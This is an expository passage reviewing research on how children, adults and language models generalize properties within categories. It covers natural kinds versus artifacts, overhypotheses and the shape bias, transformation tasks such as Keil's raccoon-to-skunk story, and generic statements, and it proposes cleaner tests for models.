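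Gelman counted a child's four answers as sensible if the child extended the fact to only the one, two or three most similar pictures. Guessing would produce such a pattern 19% of the time. Each child heard only one type of property, and the table shows the percentage of sensible patterns.

| Type of property | Examples | Preschool, natural kinds | Preschool, artifacts | Second grade, natural kinds | Second grade, artifacts |
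|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits both sorts of kind | A rabbit likes to eat alfalfa; a guitar can play cantatas | 77% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Insides, material or origin | An apple has pectin inside; a chair has urethane inside | 53% | 58% | 87% | 74% |
| Use | A flower is used for dizening; a hammer is used to make apertures | 60% | 62% | 75% | 82% |
| Accident | A fish has grass stuck to it; a cup has gum on the bottom | 9% | 9% | 30% | 26% |

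Children of both ages therefore treated accidents differently from lasting properties. Gelman describes the answers about accidents as essentially random. But a child who sensibly said No to all four pictures would also have scored low, because that pattern didn't count, so we can't tell from the percentages whether children were guessing or judging well. Only the accidents were described without unfamiliar words. Gelman checked whether this mattered by asking another 32 children to supply the lasting properties themselves, with questions such as "What does this rabbit like to eat?" Their answers followed a sensible pattern 81% of the time, so the unfamiliar words didn't cause the difference.

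Only the second graders reliably extended properties further within natural kinds than within artifacts. The difference appeared when two things had the same everyday name but looked different, such as a daffodil and a rose, or a raincoat and a fur coat. The second graders were most cautious about extending insides and materials within artifact categories, which makes sense because a chair can be made of almost anything. But they also favoured natural kinds for properties that suit artifacts too, so they applied the distinction too broadly.

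The preschoolers' answers about artifacts depended more on similarity. For two of the three types of lasting property, they extended facts further within artifact categories whose members adults considered more alike (correlations of 0.74 and 0.72). Most knew that people make artifacts, but this was evidently not enough to tell them which properties artifacts of the same kind share. When Gelman asked preschoolers about six natural kinds or six artifacts, 16 of 23 said that people make most of the artifacts, and only 3 of 25 said so of the natural kinds.

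The children drew fewer inferences about gold, diamonds and water than about any other natural kinds, although a chemist would consider these three the most uniform. A language model that matched the children would therefore be wrong about gold. A model could also match four-year-olds but differ from eight-year-olds, so anyone comparing models with people has to specify which people they mean.

### The missing test in language models

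It is hard to find any test of the chicken, tiger and hawk crossover in language models in the literature up to December 2026. Studies that use invented properties usually treat the choice of property as a detail of wording. For example, Padmanabhan and colleagues used five nonsense properties, such as "is daxable", and five that sound more real, such as "has the T9 hormone" and "is made of bergentium". Combined with four phrasings of the premise, these gave 40 surface forms. A hormone should carry over among animals better than a material does among chairs, but the experiment tested how the words "all" and "some" affect a model's answers.

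*Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Giallanza and Campbell, 2024) is probably the closest work on models. In two simulations, leading models reasoned differently about the same item when the context or the task changed, as people do. The crossover requires this flexibility, but flexibility isn't enough, because a model could change its answers with the context and still pick the wrong animal.

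A direct test would be simple. The table shows the relative probability of Yes for two invented models.

| Argument | Model with one fixed similarity | Model that adjusts to the property |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens to hawks, liver | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tigers to hawks, liver | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chickens to hawks, hunting | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Tigers to hawks, hunting | 0.20 | 0.65 |

For each model, the tester subtracts the tiger score from the chicken score for each property, then subtracts the hunting difference from the liver difference. The fixed model's chicken score is 0.40 higher for both properties, so the effect of the property is zero. The flexible model's chicken score is 0.40 higher for the liver, but its tiger score is 0.30 higher for hunting, so the effect is 0.70. The subtraction cancels out a model's general tendency to answer Yes and any tendency to answer Yes more often about anatomy.

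The tester couldn't reuse the original property, though, because hawks hunt by day. A model could use that fact to answer that hawks don't prefer to feed at night, regardless of the premise about tigers. An invented hunting technique would work better, as long as the wording makes clear that it is a way of catching prey.

### Wings and passengers

How common a property is doesn't determine how far it extends to new cases. Gelman points out that cars in the 1920s were reliably black, but that this was a good guide to the colour of new cars for only a few years, whereas the colour of giraffes' fur will remain a good guide far into the future. A learner who knew only the percentages would have treated the two properties alike.

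Psychologists draw a related distinction between principled properties, which things have because of the kind they are, and statistical properties, which are merely common among things of that kind. Having a roof is a principled property of barns, while being red is a statistical one. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, Carey and Prasada, 2021) lists several signs of the difference. People more readily accept "because it is a barn" as an explanation for why a barn has a roof than for why it is red. They also think something is wrong with a barn that has no roof, but not with a barn that isn't red. These differences remain even when the properties compared are equally common.

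Haward and colleagues then tested whether 510 adults would apply the distinction to eight kinds that were new to them, including a furry animal called a blick. Some participants read that the animal "has fur because it is a blick" or one of three similar statements. Others read that almost all blicks have fur, or simply that this one has fur and is a blick. Everyone then saw a blick without fur and judged whether there was something wrong with it. Only the statements that tied fur to being a blick led people to think so; even reading that almost all blicks have fur did not.

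Haward and colleagues conclude that the distinction is part of how people represent any kind. Their main alternative was that people learn each sign separately for each kind and property. The experiment counts against this because nobody had learned anything about blicks. But people might instead have learned from thousands of familiar kinds that these signs go together, and applied that general rule to blicks.

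### Can a model learn the distinction from text?

The sentences "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes carry passengers" have the same grammatical form, so some psychologists have argued that people could not learn the difference between them by association and must be born sensitive to it. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026) tested this argument on eight language models.

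First, 84 American adults rated 208 general statements. They rated how true each statement was on a scale from −3 to 3, either in its plain form or with the kind as the reason, as in "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings." They also rated how likely members of the kind are to have the property, such as how likely airplanes are to have wings. No participant rated the same statement in more than one way. The statement about wings averaged 2.9 in the plain form and 2.6 with the added reason, while the average for the statement about passengers fell from 1.8 to 0.6.

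Principled properties also tend to be more common, so a model could seem to recognize them when it is only responding to how common they are. Hu and colleagues used regression to remove this effect. Roughly, this tests whether a rating still distinguishes principled from statistical properties when both are equally common. People's ratings with the added reason still distinguished them almost as well as before.

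Six of the models, including BERT and GPT-2, were small by current standards, with 11 to 125 million parameters. Hu and colleagues tested these models by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or phrases, rather than by asking them questions. For example, they measured how similar the embedding of "airplanes" was to that of "have wings". A kind's embedding was more similar to those of its principled properties than to those of its statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common the properties are.

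GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead answered the same rating question as people, 15 times for each statement. After the same control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two types (t = 2.05, p = .04), while GPT-4's clearly did (t = 5.18, p < .00001). Both models also agreed with people more closely on individual items, with correlations of 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4, compared with 0.21 to 0.28 for the models tested with embeddings.

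The method changed between BERT and GPT-4, so the results may not show steady progress. An embedding comparison gives one number for airplanes and wings, which reflects every way the two are connected. It can't separate "airplanes have wings" from "airplanes have wings because they are airplanes", the contrast that reveals the distinction in people. Giallanza and Campbell's simulations make the problem more serious, because embeddings were less sensitive to context than the models' answers were. So the older models may have failed because they lacked the distinction or because the method couldn't detect it. Researchers could find out by measuring the probability that GPT-2 assigns to "have wings" and "carry passengers" after "Because they are airplanes, airplanes".

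GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same question, so the improvement between them is more convincing. Hu and colleagues present GPT-4 as proof that a model can in principle learn the distinction from language alone. This goes a little too far, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data and GPT-4 also learned from people's feedback on its answers. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a system that learns by association can't represent the distinction at all.

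GPT-4 was also rating familiar kinds, and it may have learned about airplanes' wings one fact at a time. The blick experiment would be a better test of projection. A model that has read only that a blick has fur because it is a blick should infer that something is wrong with a blick without fur. It should be less likely to infer this after reading that almost all blicks have fur.

### How much one example is worth

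People also have expectations about kinds they know nothing about. An overhypothesis is a learned expectation about which sorts of property are uniform within categories of a given sort. In Goodman's example, suppose you empty several bags of marbles from a stack and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. If you then draw a single black marble from a new bag, you will expect the rest of that bag to be black, because you have learned that the marbles in each bag are the same color.

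Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this idea into a calculation with two main quantities:

- β is the share of things that have the property, averaged over all the categories.
- α measures how mixed the individual categories are. If α is close to zero, nearly all members of a category have the property or nearly none do. If α is large, every category has roughly the average mixture.

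For known values of α and β, suppose a learner has seen *n* members of a new category and *k* of them had the property. The model's estimate that the next member has it is

(αβ + k) / (α + n)

It is as if the learner had already seen α members of the new category and a share β of them had the property. After one example with the property, the formula becomes (αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

If β is 0.1, one thing in ten has the property overall. When α is 0.1, the estimate after one example is (0.01 + 1) / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.92. When α is 10, it is (1 + 1) / (10 + 1), or about 0.18. The table gives the estimates for other numbers of examples, all of which have the property.

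| Examples seen | Estimate if α = 0.1 | Estimate if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 20 | More than 0.99 | 0.70 |

The middle column describes someone who finds a new metal. Even if only one substance in ten conducts electricity, a single conducting sample is nearly conclusive evidence that other samples of the metal will conduct too, because samples of the same substance behave alike. The right-hand column describes someone who meets one obese member of an unknown tribe. Body weight varies within every tribe, so one obese person is weak evidence about the others, and twenty are much stronger evidence. The students who imagined exploring an island showed the same contrast, although their estimates for obesity were higher than these invented values would give.

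The model infers α and β from other categories rather than having them set in advance. Kemp and colleagues simulated 20 tribes with 20 observed members each. Skin colour was the same throughout each tribe, while the rate of obesity ranged from 10% to 40%. Given one brown-skinned, obese member of a new tribe, the model estimated that about 99% of the tribe was brown-skinned, but it took many more cases for it to predict that most of the tribe was obese. A version that could not learn α and β estimated 75% for both properties, because data from the other tribes could not affect its estimates for the new one.

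### The shape bias

By the age of two, children who learn the name of a new object extend it more readily to objects with the same shape than to objects with the same colour or texture. This preference, called the shape bias, looks like an overhypothesis about artifacts, since things that share a name such as "cup" usually share a shape.

Children can learn the bias from a few examples. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2002), which Kemp and colleagues describe, 17-month-olds played with two examples from each of four invented categories over eight weeks. The two "zups", for example, had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The researchers then showed the children an object from a new category and asked them to find another of the same kind among three objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The children chose the object with the same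 shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repetition. Children don't normally do this even at 19 months. The training also increased the number of object names the 17-month-olds used in everyday life.

The formula shows why eight toys might be enough. Suppose there are ten equally common shapes, so β is 0.1 for each. If α is 0.1, the second zup has the same shape as the first with a probability of 0.92. If α is 10, the probability is only 0.18, so a matching pair favours the lower value by about five to one. Four matching pairs favour it by about 5.05⁴, or 650 to one. The learner can be confident about categories in general while still unsure about each one. Kemp and colleagues' model predicts that, for a fixed number of examples, the best way to teach the bias is to show two from each of as many categories as possible. The learner would find out nothing about uniformity within categories from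 one example of each, and little about the other categories from many examples of just two.

The model doesn't explain everything that Smith and colleagues found. Another group of children had the same training without names, hearing "here is one, here is another" instead. They learned the four categories but didn't extend the preference for shape to new ones. The model predicts no such difference if the children know which toys belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have realized that the toys formed categories.

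A shape bias is useful for learning about cups but not about sand. Before the age of three, children seem to know that shape is uniform within categories of objects and varies within substances, and that the reverse is true of colour. An extended version of the model can learn this too. It sorts categories into groups, each with its own values of α and β, with a bias towards few groups. Kemp and colleagues gave it two examples from each of two object categories and two substance categories, without labelling which were which. It separated the objects from the substances, then matched a new solid thing by shape and a new non-solid thing by material.

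Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that such a learner needs some initial assumptions. Their model already treats a shape it has never seen as a shape, and it has starting probabilities for α and β. These assumptions are much weaker than a built-in shape bias, but Goodman's argument that past cases alone can't determine what a learner should project still applies.

### Small language models and new nouns

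Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small language models (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) form an overhypothesis about shape. The models learned only from invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing," where "mundi" stands for a shape, "zeppo" for a colour and "frell" for a texture. Every blicket was mundi, but the colours and textures varied. The main training text had 32 such categories with 12 to 16 examples each. Cacioli also wrote seven altered versions, including one that removed the regularity about shape, and trained three sizes of model on each of the eight texts from five random starting points, for a total of 120 runs.

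The models chose the right shape over a wrong one 100% of the time for nouns from the training text, but 50% to 52% of the time for new nouns, where guessing would give 50%. Cacioli concludes that predicting the next word, at least at this scale, teaches a model individual facts but not the general rule that shape is uniform.

The results for new nouns don't support this conclusion, because the main test never gave an example of the new category. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that all members of a category have the same shape, and then has to choose between two shapes for a "zull", a word it has never seen. The rule implies that all zulls have the same shape, but not which one. In the table of estimates above, the first row is the same for both values of α because an overhypothesis makes no difference until the learner sees an example. An ideal learner would also have scored 50%,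 so the test doesn't meet the basic requirement that such a learner could beat chance. For the same reason, larger models' failure to do better isn't evidence about the effect of size.

Cacioli calculated that an ideal learner would infer strong uniformity from the normal training text (α = 0.005) and much less from the scrambled version (α = 0.78). This confirms that the normal text contained the regularity, but it doesn't make the new-noun questions answerable.

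A follow-up test more closely resembled Goodman's bags example. Cacioli inserted one example before the question, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing." An ideal learner with α = 0.005 would then be more than 99% sure that the next zull is sallo, and no surer than before about any other new noun. In the models, the average rank of the correct shape improved from 5.65 to 4.28, where 1 is the top choice. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. Apparently the example made "sallo" more probable in general, and the models learned nothing specific about zulls.

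This is better evidence of a failure, but the models may have extended the shape to the wrong noun because they could hardly tell the two nouns apart. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, called a word vector, which it adjusts during training. The new nouns never appeared in training, so their vectors kept their random starting values. As a result, the models' internal responses to different new nouns were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for nouns they had learned. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the vectors of learned nouns, the responses became as varied as they were for learned nouns.

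Another of Cacioli's experiments does show that the models were taking a shortcut. In one version of the text, some categories were uniform in texture instead of shape, and the form of the sentence indicated which. The models chose the right texture 98% to 100% of the time when given the sentence form, but only 14% to 24% of the time when given the noun alone. They had learned which sort of word fits each sentence pattern instead of which property is uniform for each category. Cacioli notes that the repetitive sentences may have encouraged this, and cites work by Kawata and colleagues showing that varied training data favour more general solutions.

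### Learned biases in other networks

Other neural networks have learned biases of this general type. In 2005, Colunga and Smith built a small network that learned from lists of features, not sentences, to match solid objects by shape and non-solid ones by material, as young children do. Kemp and colleagues object that the network judged new objects by how similar its internal responses to them were, which isn't the same as judging whether they belong to one category. But the network's answers resembled those of Kemp and colleagues' own model, so being a neural network doesn't in itself prevent a model from learning a shape bias.

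Lake and Baroni obtained related results in 2023 with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They used meta-learning, which trains a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from a few examples. Each problem had its own invented grammar, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing one. According to Cacioli, the trained network showed humanlike biases, including a tendency to match a new word to something that doesn't have a name yet. Like the preference for shape, this is a general bias about words that the network applied to new ones.

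Larger models may pick up some expectations of this type without special training. The models in *Latent Taxonomies*, which had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, learned invented categories by predicting the next token, then extended properties that first appeared in the prompt according to those categories. This doesn't directly contradict Cacioli's result, because the models succeeded with new properties, while the shape bias requires success with new categories. But it counts against the broader idea that next-token prediction teaches a model only separate facts.

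A fairer test of overhypotheses would put all the evidence in the prompt. The prompt could describe two examples from each of several invented categories, with the examples in each category sharing a shape but differing in colour. It would then give one example of a new category and ask which of two other objects belongs to it, one with the same shape as the example or one with the same colour. A current model might choose by shape only because its training text covers objects such as cups and hammers, which are grouped by shape. Half of the prompts should therefore use categories whose examples share a colour but differ in shape. On those prompts, a model that learns from the examples would choose by colour, while one with a fixed shape bias would still choose by shape.

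## Whether a changed thing keeps its kind

Suppose surgeons shave a raccoon, dye it black with a white stripe and sew in a sac of foul-smelling liquid, so that it looks and smells like a skunk. Someone who thinks it is still a raccoon should expect it to have a raccoon's bones and, if it mates with another raccoon, raccoon young, while someone who thinks it has become a skunk has reason to expect a skunk's bones and young. People's expectations of the animal therefore depend partly on whether they think it has kept its kind. In a transformation task, a thing's appearance, insides or purpose is changed, and the question is whether it is still the same kind of thing.

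### The raccoon, the horse and the dog

The psychologist Frank Keil published the raccoon story in 1989. *Teleological essentialism across development* (Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that kindergartners (average age 5.8) thought the animal was now a skunk, while fourth graders (9.9) thought it was still a raccoon. One kindergartner explained, "Because it looks like a skunk, it smells like a skunk." *You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) reports that children of kindergarten age are likely to call the animal a skunk even if its parents or babies are raccoons. Young children do better when the two things are less alike. Gelman reports that four- and five-year-olds think a porcupine that looks like a cactus is still a porcupine.

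Keil also ran a discovery experiment, in which nobody alters the animal. In the story, scientists find that an animal that looks and acts like a horse has the insides and ancestry of a cow. Again, younger children tended to go by appearance and older ones by insides and ancestry, but the older children reached this answer later and less confidently than they did for the raccoon.

In *Insides and essences*, Gelman and Wellman (1991) argued that Keil's task underestimates young children, because a child may know that insides matter and still be unsure which of two names fits an altered animal. Keil also never changed the insides without changing the outside. So Gelman and Wellman asked 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds to imagine, for example, a dog without its blood and bones, a dog without its fur and a dog that stands up. After each change they asked, "Is it still a dog?" and "Can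 it still bark and eat dog food?" The table gives the average share of answers that reported a change, for seven things including a dog, an egg, a book and a car.

| Change | No longer the same thing | No longer does what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Insides removed | 72% | 92% |
| Outer layer removed | 35% | 29% |
| Moved | 12% | 15% |

When the experimenter emptied a jar, a toy box or a refrigerator, only 17% of answers were that it was no longer the same thing, so the children did not think that insides always matter. But the comparison between insides and outsides was uneven, because a dog can live without its fur but not without its blood. The children also gave similar answers about animals and artifacts. They evidently knew which parts make things work, but this is different from believing that dogs have a hidden nature.

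Another of Gelman and Wellman's studies comes closer to projection. Children aged four and five heard about Edith, a newborn cow that goes to live with pigs and never sees another cow. They then said whether the grown Edith has a straight or a curly tail, and whether she says "moo" or "oink". The experimenter had already told them that Edith is a cow, so the questions measured what they expected of a cow in an unusual place. Gelman reports in a review that preschoolers usually answer such questions according to the animal's birth. For instance, they expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas.

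Gelman notes that children who pass one test of essentialism don't always pass another. For example, first graders who learn that a trait is inborn don't conclude that it cannot change.

### Is the essence a purpose?

Essentialists have usually assumed that people think of an essence as something hidden, like DNA or a chemical structure, and don't attribute one to artifacts. Rose and Nichols (2020), in *Teleological Essentialism*, propose that people think of the essence as a purpose, which artifacts can have too. They first asked 40 people for the "true purpose" of several things. Most said that vultures are for eating dead animals and hummingbirds for pollinating flowers.

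In the first main study, some participants read about scientists who reshape and paint a vulture until it looks like a hummingbird. Half of them read that the creature still only eats dead animals, and the other half that it now only pollinates flowers. Other participants read about a hot plate that scientists turn into a clock, or a magnetic mineral that they make look like coal. The 372 people who passed the comprehension checks rated what the thing was on a seven-point scale. Purpose had a large effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.46, which means that it accounted for roughly 46% of the variation in ratings after setting the other factors aside.

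A second study kept the appearance the same but swapped the insides, so that a hummingbird had a vulture's insides. Rose and Nichols report that purpose still mattered, again with an effect of 0.46. However, they print identical statistics for the question of what the thing was and the question of whether it had kept its purpose. One set is probably a copying error, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

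The third study is more relevant to projection because it asked about offspring. The scientists put the altered thing and an ordinary one into a machine that "works just like fertilization in animals", and 750 people judged what would come out. As Rose and Nichols found, the altered thing's purpose affected these judgments, but less (0.14) than it affected what people called the thing itself (0.48).

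Children also take purpose into account. Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues told 40 children aged 4 to 12 about operations such as turning a bee into a spider. Changing the animal's purpose cut the odds that a child called it the same animal by 78%, and changing its appearance cut them by 85%. The two effects were too close to tell apart.

All these studies have the weakness that they don't separate a creature's purpose from its behaviour. People might call a creature that makes honey and spins no webs a bee because it acts like one, without thinking that bees have a purpose. Eleonore Neufeld has objected that purpose may only be a clue to a creature's insides, since a creature that makes honey presumably has the organs for it. The study with swapped insides partly answers this objection, but readers could still suspect that the surgeons left something important behind.

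### Two criteria, or no essence

The raccoon question assumes that the animal is one thing or the other. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested whether people accept this assumption. They used the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story, in which a liquid looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but has a different chemical structure. Most philosophers say it isn't water. Participants could answer that it is water, that it is not water, or that it is water in one sense but ultimately not truly water in another. Other participants got similar stories about gold or tigers.

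Of the 391 people who passed the comprehension checks, those who read that the thing looked the same tended to prefer the third answer, which 68% chose for gold, 54% for water and 42% for tigers. When the thing also looked different, only 15% to 25% chose the third answer, and 69% to 81% said that the thing was not a member of the kind at all. This drop suggests that people did not choose the third answer merely as an easy compromise.

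Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria, one for appearance and ordinary use and one for deeper causes, and that the situation determines which they apply. The liquid fully meets the first criterion and fully fails the second, so this differs from treating it as a borderline case. The criteria also support different predictions, since someone can expect the liquid to quench thirst like water but not to split into hydrogen and oxygen. If people think about the raccoon in this way, making them choose one name for it captures only part of what they believe.

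The philosopher Michael Strevens doubts that essences are needed to explain such judgments. He argued in 2000 that people need only believe that something about being a tiger causes stripes, not that this something is a single hidden essence. A person with only the causal belief would still expect the next tiger to have stripes and a painted tiger to have striped cubs.

Keil's discovery experiment gives this view some support. If children thought that an animal's essence was inside it, learning that the "horse" has a cow's insides should convince them that it is a cow, and they should find the raccoon story no easier than the horse story. But in the raccoon story they know what the animal was to begin with, and they may simply think that animals stay what they are. Critics replied that Strevens's proposal is too loose to predict the main findings about essentialism.

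Ahn, Taylor and colleagues, in *Causal essentialism in kinds*, found that people believe a category's members share an essence that causes their visible features, but mainly when they regard the category as an existing kind, and less when it is arbitrary. This fits essentialism, but it doesn't rule out Strevens's view, since people would also expect fewer causal connections in an arbitrary category. Correct answers about a changed animal therefore can't show that a language model believes in essences, because knowing what causes what could produce the same answers.

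### GPT-3 and BLOOM on the classic stories

Zhang and colleagues ran the main study of transformation tasks in language models. It is now of historical interest because its models, GPT-3 and BLOOM, date from 2022 or earlier. The researchers used published experiments by Keil, Gelman and Wellman, and Rose and Nichols, along with others by Barton and Komatsu (1989), Hampton and colleagues (2007) and Waxman and colleagues (2007). These included both transformation tasks and nature-or-nurture tasks like the story of Edith. Each model answered 50 times in each of 129 conditions. The table shows how often the answers matched the majority answer in the original study.

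| Original study | Task | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues (2007) | Transformation | 91% | 68% |
| Rose and Nichols (2019) | Transformation | 75% | 48% |
| Barton and Komatsu (1989) | Transformation | 72% | 2% |
| Rose and Nichols (2020) | Nature or nurture | 70% | 65% |
| Rose and Nichols (2019) | Nature or nurture | 69% | 48% |
| Rose and Nichols (2020) | Transformation | 63% | 59% |
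| Keil (1989) | Transformation | 49% | 42% |
| Gelman and Wellman (1991) | Transformation | 37% | 75% |
| Gelman and Wellman (1991) | Nature or nurture | 19% | 40% |
| Waxman and colleagues (2007) | Nature or nurture | 7% | 27% |

GPT-3 matched people's answers poorly on the classic tests of essentialism and better when the story mentioned a purpose or a material. Its high score on the study by Hampton and colleagues is little evidence of essentialism, because the animals came to both look and act like another species, and people said they had become that species. The score for Keil's experiment is hard to interpret because his kindergartners and fourth graders gave opposite answers about the raccoon, and a model can't match both.

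Zhang and colleagues wrote three experiments of their own. They used four living natural kinds (chicken, cow, worm, bat), four non-living ones (lightning, cloud, sun, soil) and four artifacts (bed, microwave, lotion, keychain). They asked GPT-3 for the purpose of each and used its most common answer. In one story, scientists perform a procedure to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but it doesn't produce eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. The model had to classify the result as a chicken or a worm.

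The second experiment used materials, also from GPT-3, instead of purposes. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the probability that the model named the new thing.

| Experiment | What changed | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose | 80 | 15 |
| 1 | Appearance | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | Material | 46 | 8 |
| 2 | Appearance | 26 | 4 |

The third experiment varied purpose, material and appearance at once. In GPT-3, purpose had a larger effect than material, by 74 points for artifacts, 59 for living things and only 7 for non-living natural kinds. Material had a larger effect than appearance, by 14 points for artifacts and living things and 43 for non-living natural kinds. BLOOM's results were weak and inconsistent, and many of its answers were too unclear to count as either name.

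In the second experiment, material mattered 17 points less for animals than for artifacts, and 23 points less than for non-living natural kinds. This fits badly with the traditional account of essentialism. If GPT-3's answers reflected the belief that animals have a hidden inner nature, material should have mattered most for animals.

### Does language alone produce essentialist beliefs?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs. They reason that GPT-3 learned only from text and still categorized things by their essential properties. This shows at most that such beliefs could come from language, not that children's do, since children hear far less language than GPT-3 processed and also handle real animals.

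It is also doubtful that GPT-3's answers reflect a belief about essences. The question about the chicken is easy to answer by association. GPT-3 itself most often gave "decomposes organic matter" as the purpose of a worm, and the story says that the thing does only this and produces no eggs. A program that picked the name most closely connected with that activity would also have answered "worm". Zhang and colleagues consider this objection and reply that transformation is the classic, and arguably the best, test of essentialist thinking, but a model can still pass this version of the test without such thinking.

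The researchers could test whether the model's answers depend on the thing's history by leaving out the procedure. They would describe something that looks like a chicken, lays no eggs and decomposes organic matter, without mentioning what it used to be. If the model gave the same answers as it did to the original story, those answers didn't depend on the history. For an essentialist, history should matter, because a thing that began as a chicken has a chicken's nature unless something removed it.

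GPT-3's low scores on the older studies also count against the conclusion. If text transmits essentialism, a model trained on text should do well on the story of the cow among pigs, which needs no pictures. But this evidence is weaker than it looks because Zhang and colleagues used a smaller version of GPT-3 (text-curie-001) for the older studies than for their own experiments (text-davinci-002). They therefore could not check the difference between purpose and other information in the first table against the second table on the same model.

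### Mops, pencils and whistles

Understanding what a mop is takes more than knowing which features go with the word. Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman proposed in 2004 that people use a causal model with two chains. The maker's purpose affects the object's physical structure, and the user's goal affects how they use it. The structure and the user's actions then determine whether the floor gets dry. Once people know the structure, the maker's purpose should matter much less, because it affects the outcome mainly through the structure.

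In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave language models original stories and altered versions that each spoil one element. In one original story, Jane makes an object for wiping up water by fixing thick cloth to a stick, and John later presses it against a spill. One altered version replaces the cloth with plastic bags. The models rated from 1 to 7 whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop, whether the story illustrated a mop's function and whether John probably wiped up the spill. The table shows how far the average rating fell for the first and last questions, across stories about mops, pencils and whistles.

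| What the story spoils | Name: people | Name: GPT-4 | Outcome: people | Outcome: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for making it | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| User's goal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| User's action | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Physical structure | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-4's answers were close to people's, with a correlation of 0.92 over all three questions. It also distinguished what an object is called from what happens when it is used. For example, a mop used wrongly leaves the floor wet but is still largely a mop. GPT-3 did not make this distinction and gave similar patterns of answers to all the questions. Its ratings agreed with the causal model in only three of six key comparisons, although it did better when it could answer Yes or No.

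A 2024 version of the study, *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, added the open model Falcon-40B. Falcon agreed with the causal model in all 12 comparisons in the first experiment but was less humanlike in the second. When the story spoiled the reason for making the object, the user's goal or both, ratings from people, GPT-4 and GPT-3 reliably fell, but Falcon's did not.

Musker and Pavlick suggest that the human test may not detect concepts that come from dealing with physical things, although psychologists thought it did. They don't conclude that GPT-4 understands objects as people do. The test materials had also been in print since 2004, and they cover only three objects.

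### Newer models and the missing question

As of December 2026, researchers do not seem to have published a transformation test of any model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), studies GPT-2 Small and three newer models with three or four billion parameters. It identifies parts of each network that are necessary and sufficient for distinguishing living or sentient things from others on one task, though these parts worked better on some related tasks than on others. A model needs a distinction like this to treat a raccoon differently from a coffeepot, but the experiments don't include cases where one thing is changed into another.

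GPT-4's only published answer to Keil's raccoon question comes from Han and colleagues, who posed the question in 2023. The answer was that the animal was still a raccoon because its genetic makeup had not changed. GPT-3.5's answer was that it was both a skunk and a raccoon, which Tobia and colleagues might consider a good description of how people think. Both models classified a coffeepot rebuilt to hold bird food as a bird feeder.

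Han and colleagues warn that the models had probably seen these questions in training. When researchers gave Google's model LaMDA well-known tasks from child psychology, it cited the original papers, so for *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) they changed the names, objects and invented words. A new transformation test should do the same and use a different example from the raccoon.

A test should also ask which properties the changed thing keeps. In their own questions, Zhang and colleagues asked only what the thing was, and its name is an unreliable guide to its properties. GPT-4's coffeepot may well have become a bird feeder, but it is still made of the same metal and will rust as before.

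In an invented example, a prompt describes a beaver that vets have operated on so that it looks like an otter, with a narrow tail. The prompt also states that all beavers and no otters have a protein called velrin in their blood, and that the operation didn't affect the blood. The table shows how three imagined models might answer.

| Question | Goes by appearance | Gives it every beaver property | Follows causes |
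|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a narrow tail? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it have velrin in its blood? | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it mates with another beaver, will the young grow narrow tails? | Yes | No | No |

The model that follows causes might call the animal a beaver, an otter or a bit of both, and its answers would be equally good whichever it chose. The model that gives the animal every beaver property would pass Keil's test but be wrong about the tail. The tester should ask for the name and for each property in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

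## Generalizations stated in words, and their exceptions

The prompt about the altered beaver includes the statement that all beavers have velrin in their blood. If the statement were only "beavers have velrin", most readers would still expect the next beaver to have it, but they would be less surprised by one without it. From "some beavers have velrin", they couldn't tell whether the next beaver would have it. People learn many properties from sentences like these rather than from examples, so the wording affects how far they extend a property. "Beavers have velrin" is a generic, a sentence that generalizes about a kind without using a word such as "all", "most" or "some".

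### All bears, bears and some bears

In 2002, Gelman, Star and Flukes tested how wording affects generalization, in an experiment that Padmanabhan and colleagues later repeated with language models. Four-year-olds and adults heard that all bears, bears or some bears have an unfamiliar property, and then said whether a particular bear has it. Both groups extended the property most after "all bears", less after "bears" and least after "some bears".

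This bear must have whatever all bears have, so logic alone settles the question about "all bears" but not the one about "bears". Answers about the generic "bears" therefore reveal more about how people project. Children also start using generics before they use sentences with "all", although "all" is much easier to define in logic.

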